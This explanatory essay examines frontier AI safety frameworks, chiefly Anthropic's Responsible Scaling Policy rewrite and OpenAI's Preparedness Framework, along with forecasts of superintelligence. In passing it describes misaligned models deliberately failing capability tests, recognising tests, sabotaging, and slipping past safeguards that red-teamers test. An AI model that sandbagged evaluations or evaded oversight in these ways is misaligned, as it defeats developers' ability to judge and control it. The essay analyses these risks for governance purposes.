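# AI developers' safety frameworks and the case for scaling without a published superintelligence plan

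## What safety frameworks are and why superintelligence tests them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models has them. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They all improve their models by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training, along with better methods. A developer has only limited control over which abilities scaling brings. A model that gets better at teaching chemistry to students also gets better at teaching it to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, and the companies wrote their frameworks with cases like this in mind.

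Some of these companies expect scaling to lead to superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the current term is recursive self-improvement. Developers are now deliberately pursuing the first step of Good's argument. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

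A very capable model could do catastrophic harm in two ways. A person might misuse it, as in the nerve agent case, or the model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and they cannot yet inspect the finished model to determine what aims it has learned. Misalignment in a weak model is mostly a nuisance because people notice the bad behaviour and correct it, but they may not notice it when overseeing a system that outperforms them.

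### The if-then form

Nearly all safety frameworks take the basic form of a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it this way: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

In a hypothetical example, a company decides that it would be dangerous to sell a model able to guide someone with no hacking experience through shutting down a city's water supply. That level of ability is the capability threshold. The company cannot test the model on a real city, so it builds twenty mock water plants and asks volunteers to attack them with the model's help. It sets a warning level well below the threshold. If the volunteers get into three plants, the company will act as though the model had the full ability. They get into five,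 so the framework requires safeguards. These are a filter on requests about industrial control systems, monitoring of accounts that keep trying, and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). A named executive then reviews the results and the safeguards, and either releases the model or holds it back until the filter works.

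The test is the hardest part to get right. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, in the ideal experiment for biological and chemical weapons, novices would be given the model and some equipment to find out whether they could build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with harmless substitutes, but this is expensive and takes months. Mostly they give the model a much easier task, such as answering written biology questions, and reason that a model that fails the easy task could not manage the hard one. This reasoning holds only if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, since different prompts, extra training or better tools can reveal abilities that a first attempt missed. The early alarm in the water example allows for these missed abilities.

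Part of the form's appeal was political. People who thought dangerous capabilities were imminent and people who thought they might never come could sign the same conditional promise, since the second group expected it to require little more than some testing.

### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted protections into "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause if the protections for the next level were not ready, but dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", which rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. After accounting for safeguards, OpenAI would release only models rated medium or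 below and continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which came next, named thresholds but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case.

Governments then turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protection, and explain what the company would do if it reached them. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". However,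 the commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and twelve had published frameworks by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A year later the number was still twelve, including Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection among the signatories that missed the deadline. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the existing frameworks.

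Having a framework is little evidence that it is a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found that a company that copied every peer's best practices would reach 54%, three times the median score. The main problem it identified was vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. The frameworks have grown fuller since, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judges that they still have "weak teeth" and notes that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

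### When superintelligence might arrive

In November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters concluded that superintelligence may be about a year away. If it were decades away, developers could improve their safety frameworks gradually.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and in January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported 2034 as its new date for superintelligence. By April the forecasts were shortening again, and on 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier. All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly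 the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss every human researcher than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it comes close to superintelligence as defined above.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that figure by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then used several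 methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the third quarter of 2027, extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

Much therefore depends on one report, which Anthropic commissioned. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

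The most direct reply, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), came twelve days later. Tadepalli had at first endorsed METR's findings but then grew doubtful. One objection is that the report measures how much AI speeds up AI research, but does not address whether a system that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, where data may be slow to collect. Another is that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which alone could explain a good part of the acceleration.

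Tadepalli also distrusts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to twelve times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which few people there would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to have current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a gain of about 1.3 times. The question left out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the true gain is presumably larger, as Tadepalli acknowledges, but still far below sevenfold.

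The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects slower change for a more general reason. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, because people still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI. Narayanan expects the same pattern in AI research.

Past forecasting errors count somewhat against the slower view. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, and that the forecasters with the best general records had underestimated it most. But the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast by years, in both directions, within twelve months. On this evidence, Mowshowitz (2026) seems about right in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher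 in 2027 is a serious possibility, though somewhat less likely than not, and that a plan that fails if one arrives then is a bad plan. If it arrived in 2034 instead, developers would have more time but would still have work to do now.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI companies and superintelligence often slide between three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

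A reader can determine what a framework obliges a company to do by reading the policy, including its exceptions and the company's right to amend it, and then looking at what the company did when a model reached a threshold. Expert opinion about the dangers of superintelligence is irrelevant to this question.

A superintelligence plan is a company's public account of how it would make superintelligent systems safe, how it would check that it had succeeded, and when it would stop. The evidence for whether a company has one is what it has published. A company can follow its framework fully without having such a plan, because it never promised one there, and it can publish an excellent plan and still break its framework.

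The texts alone don't settle whether a company can justify continuing to scale without a plan. That also depends on what rivals would do if one company stopped, what the world would lose by waiting, and how likely a catastrophe is. One can consistently hold that a company with no plan is right to continue because a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead, or that a company that has fully followed its framework should stop anyway.

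Confusing a safety framework with a plan for superintelligence leads to bad arguments on both sides. Defenders make this mistake when they answer "where is your plan?" by pointing to the framework, and critics make it when they treat the absence of a plan as a broken promise.

### Why a framework for the next level is not a plan

Even a good framework may not be able to serve as the plan for superintelligence, because each part of the if-then form relies on people being able to judge the model.

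When a model fails an easy task, these tests treat that as evidence that it cannot do the dangerous one. Once a model passes all the easy tasks, its developer can no longer argue this way and must rely on judgement. This has already begun at levels far below superintelligence. According to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. The difficulty is worse for a system that outperforms its testers. They may be unable to tell whether its answers are right, and a misaligned system might fail on purpose, so its failure would not show that it lacks the dangerous capability.

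Safeguards have a similar weakness. Filters, account monitoring and security for the weights guard mainly against people, whether users or thieves. Developers test these safeguards by red-teaming: a team of experts tries to break through, and the safeguard passes if the team fails. A pass is decent evidence that the safeguard would stop other people, but poor evidence that it would stop a system more capable than the team. A filter on users' requests also does little to reduce the danger if it comes from the model's own aims.

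Anthropic once specified protections for two levels beyond its current models. Williams and Freund note that its policy now covers only the next level, because the company came to think that specifying more was "overly rigid". The change makes sense because protections drafted years ahead for unfamiliar systems may turn out to be the wrong ones, and a company that plans one level at a time can use what it learned from the last. But this approach requires enough time between levels to build new tests and safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that fast progress might bring extremely dangerous capabilities before if-then commitments were ready to contain them. If AI systems take over AI research, models could cross several thresholds in the time a company now needs to prepare for one.

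## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its promise to pause

The largest of Anthropic's eight amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause. Critics say the company broke its word, while the rewrite's main author says the change fixed a design flaw. Much of the dispute is about exceptions that Anthropic had written into the policy from the start.

### The promise and its exceptions

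Version 1.0 paired each AI Safety Level (ASL) with two sets of protections. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft, before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures, mainly defences against misuse, before it released one. In bold type, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet these requirements. A footnote added that Anthropic would judge its models' danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

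Williams and Freund quote the one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described it as more flexible but said that the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published in May 2025, still called the policy "a public commitment" to that effect in its first sentence. A footnote made the whole commitment conditional, though someone who read only the first page would have thought it firm. The exception had also grown broader. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another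 developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also have to press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a malicious actor to be on the brink of causing a catastrophe. A competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough, and that could easily happen in an industry where several companies are months apart.

Anthropic loosened smaller requirements too. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but in March 2025 it withdrew that promise as needlessly complex. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. When Anthropic reviewed its first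 year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, but the episodes show how readily it could adjust a requirement that had become awkward.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise altogether. The company explained that the risk to society depends on all developers together, so if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could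 lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### What the current version promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, centres on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers misaligned AI systems in positions where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last is the automated research threshold, for AI that can do or greatly speed up the work of AI researchers. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a second lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations in the second column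 unilaterally.

The rest of the policy deals mostly with procedure. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger of its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated safety targets. Two offices matter for what follows: the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in choosing the company's board.

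| Provision | Kind | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3 | Unilateral commitment | Whenever a model reaches a weapons threshold |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Unilateral commitment | Always |
| Commission an outside check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | Unilateral commitment | About once a year |
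| Get the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report | Conditional commitment | When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead |
| Submit a Risk Report to full external review | Conditional commitment | When it covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions |
| Delay development or deployment | Conditional commitment | In two scenarios that depend on competitors |
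| Try to match a competitor's better safeguard | Conditional commitment | When the safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor |
| Meet the Roadmap's targets | Goal | Anthropic grades itself and may change the targets |
| Meet the industry-wide recommendations | Goal | No deadline |

It is unclear what Anthropic would do if it could not keep a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund point out that nothing obliges it to stop even then, because it has dropped its promise to pause.

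### Biological weapons as an example

A model reaches the lower weapons threshold, which covers known kinds of weapon, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In the company column, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers), vetting of trusted users who need an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security controls. In the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but does not guarantee that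 it will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to design such a weapon. According to the industry column, even well-funded attackers should then be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. That probably means about Security Level 4 (SL4) on the research organisation RAND's scale, which would protect against theft by states. In the company column, Anthropic promises only to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It does not repeat its expectation that it will meet the industry standard.

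Anthropic could therefore release a model that helps design new pandemic weapons, with weaker security than it believes the whole industry needs. It would have to acknowledge the gap in a Risk Report. Under version 2, the default was to wait for the stronger protections, unless the footnote applied.

Anthropic has already changed this threshold once. In version 3.0, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping a team with moderate resources and expert support to build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now also substitute for rare expertise from the weapon's design through its release, which makes it harder to reach. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether the requirement became stricter overall. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger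 better.

### When competitors' conduct can force a delay

An appendix to the policy contains its competitor clauses, which make Anthropic's duties depend on what other developers do. It sets out three scenarios, two of which can require Anthropic to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so the longest delay it can require is roughly the length of the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and the safety work needed a year, competitors would catch up after about six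 months, and Anthropic could then resume with half the work undone.

The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

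The "general upleveling" scenario applies when a competitor has an individual safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but it need not delay anything in the meantime. This is the only scenario that applies to models below the automated research threshold.

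No scenario in the policy requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. This omission is deliberate, since Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. A less obvious gap is that a model could cross both biological weapons thresholds without requiring a delay, however far ahead Anthropic was, as long as it did not also cross the automated research threshold.

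Anthropic judges whether a scenario applies. It concedes that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgement, and the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation. Because the two delay scenarios call for "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, Anthropic may usually proceed when it is uncertain. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, expects little good or harm from these provisions. He describes them as a signal of intentions more than a solution to the coordination problem. He rejected the reverse rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it could confirm that competitors were being careful. He argues that companies know too little about each other's unreleased models, and that such a rule could force a damaging stop that nobody thought wise.

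These provisions may soon be tested for the first time. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated research threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The lead scenario also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so an expected model could in principle trigger a delay. But Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when they would arrive, and it was still working out what the finding implied.

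In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it may also pause when no scenario applies. In late November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Risk Reports and who approves them

Now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, the policy relies mainly on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each kind of threat, it must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and say whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the protections meet the industry-wide recommendations. It must also explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If a much more capable model comes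 out between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it.

The reports so far are detailed. The misalignment section alone of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than sixty pages long. Its case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

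The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report and decide what follows from it, and the board and the trust are told afterwards. The procedure changes when Anthropic argues from marginal risk, meaning that its own model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses this argument even in part, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This requirement is the closest thing left to a way to stop development, because people other than the two executives can refuse, but it still depends on the company's own view of what counts as "major".

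Version 1.0 did not allow Anthropic to excuse its models by pointing to its competitors' models. Anthropic may now do this if it says so openly and the board and the trust agree.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They can publish criticism but cannot block a decision. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after Anthropic has acted. Anthropic says it wants to work towards having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

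Karnofsky says the requirement is limited because a careless reviewer could do damage that Anthropic could not counter without revealing secrets, and because few suitable organisations exist. He thinks the requirement should ideally begin at a lower level of capability. In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond the requirement. METR reviewed part of the August report with access to the unredacted text. According to Zinner, it concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, which readers of that version could not have discovered.

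### How Anthropic changes the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Even the policy's unilateral commitments, which do not depend on what competitors do, last only as long as the board wants them to.

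Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in under five months, and not always in its own favour. In April it gave the trust more power over external review. In July it committed to disclosing where it had redacted a report, but stopped guaranteeing all regular staff an unredacted copy. At least 200 employees must now receive one, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The rewrite itself took longer. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and offers this as evidence that Anthropic cannot revise its commitments at will.

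### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards sooner, give regulators tested practices to copy, and help people agree on how dangerous AI was. He never thought of them as a way to bring about a voluntary pause.

He thinks a policy drives a company's work when its targets are hard but achievable. His best example is the defence against jailbreaks, the tricks users play to get forbidden answers from a model. To stop people from getting help with weapons, Anthropic had to build classifiers, run them cheaply in its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partner companies ran them too. This work involved departments that had other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a published target.

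ASL-4 did not have this effect. People at Anthropic generally took it to mean protecting models from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought that models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not come soon. The promise also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had might force the company to stop work. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt this pressure.

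Karnofsky also thinks a pause would probably come at the wrong moment. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that pauses while the risk is this uncertain has little evidence to persuade anyone else. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would look alarmist while its competitors attracted more money and staff. He accepts that a pause could be right in other circumstances, but does not trust himself to define them in advance.

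Anthropic gave similar reasons in its official announcement: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company could hardly meet. Both Anthropic and Karnofsky support the last point partly by citing RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 (SL5) is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic changed from a commitment to an industry-wide recommendation was SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky estimates that SL4 was also out of reach in the time available, and he was well placed to judge, but RAND's statement does not establish this.

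### The objections and Anthropic's replies

The angriest objection is that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the first policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that people made major decisions on this understanding and that Anthropic benefited from it. He does not think Anthropic should now pause merely because it once said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both hold that Anthropic still owes an account of why it broke its promise,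 even if its reasons were good.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much to concede. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denies any "U-turn" and says that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. That may justify the change, but it does not answer the charge. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the policy's lines were, and never said that they could not move. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression of a binding promise. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes more. He thinks that much of the 2023 text and many of his colleagues' statements, including some of his own, made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and that this was poor judgement.

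The texts support Thomas. In 2023 Anthropic stated the promise plainly and allowed one narrow exception, so people who relied on it then have good reason to complain. People who read the footnote in version 2 have less reason. But Mowshowitz is right that version 3.0 did more than make the old exception visible. Version 2 released Anthropic from the promise only if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a weapons threshold without the stronger protections.

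Williams and Freund are more concerned about the consequences. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. A report in which the company acknowledges high risk and then justifies going ahead will not cause the same alarm. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's grey zone argument answers this worry by saying that if the evidence is ambiguous when a model reaches the threshold, the alarm will not persuade anyone. This is a fair answer about biological weapons, where he can point to a trial that settled little, but it is less convincing for dangers where the evidence might be clearer. Williams and Freund are less troubled by the loss of the promise than they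 might be, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat and skip the new reporting duties. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company was going to slow down much on its own because of such a policy, so little is lost if companies admit this. He hopes that published Risk Reports will put pressure on other companies to produce good ones.

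Critics also question how hard Anthropic has tried to change the political conditions it complains about. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it more vigorously than it has. Mowshowitz adds that its leaders have spent years playing down the urgency and so bear some responsibility for the lack of political will. Anthropic says it still thinks effective government action is achievable and will keep working towards it. The current policy requires Anthropic to describe its lobbying for safety only when it relies on marginal risk, so readers otherwise have no regular account of that work to check the claim against.

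Williams and Freund would have liked more unilateral commitments, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Karnofsky argues in general that rigid commitments go wrong when circumstances change. His argument applies well to technical requirements written years ahead, but much less well to a rule about who must approve a decision, because writing that rule doesn't require predicting what AI will be able to do.

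Mowshowitz and the GovAI researchers both doubt that Anthropic can hold itself to goals that it sets and grades alone. Mowshowitz expects targets to motivate staff less than the threat of a halt did, and wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them. Karnofsky thinks that most of the old policy's force came from everyone in the company knowing that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it. Some early evidence supports him. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of results from outside participants. Anthropic had been only moderately confident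 of success, so the target was not trivial, but Anthropic also graded the result. On balance, Williams and Freund came to favour the new policy because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep.

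## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its first model rated Critical

OpenAI's framework still promises that if a model reaches the highest risk level, the company will halt development until it has specified strong enough protections. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. OpenAI's promise had its first real test in August 2026, when the company decided that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later.

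### The High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three "tracked categories" of capability that OpenAI watches most closely are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

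OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm and be measurable, and the harm must be severe, not possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that worry OpenAI but do not meet all five go into "research categories", which the company mainly promises to study further. These include working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), and undermining safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this group and removed political persuasion from the framework, leaving it to usage rules.

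Version 2 also dropped the low and medium ratings. A model is now rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Category and level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Meet its High security standard, and add misuse safeguards before external release |
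| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level protections |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks | Meet its High security standard, add misuse safeguards before external release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
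| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level protections |

Under the Preparedness Framework's cybersecurity rules, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing down a standard. But a separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can meet that requirement only with protections that work.

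In April 2025, OpenAI had not written a Critical standard. The detailed examples in the framework's appendix are for High models. OpenAI said it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning scores, and can follow them with slower studies by experts. It treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead.

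"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept any remaining risk, or decide without the group. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the group's chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring from a company under nonprofit control into a public benefit corporation, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

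The framework sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. The advisory group considers the model's capability, the evidence for the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It must also try to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That instruction matters for the halt provision, because stopping all development would be among the most disruptive steps the group could recommend.

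### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework also lets it lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

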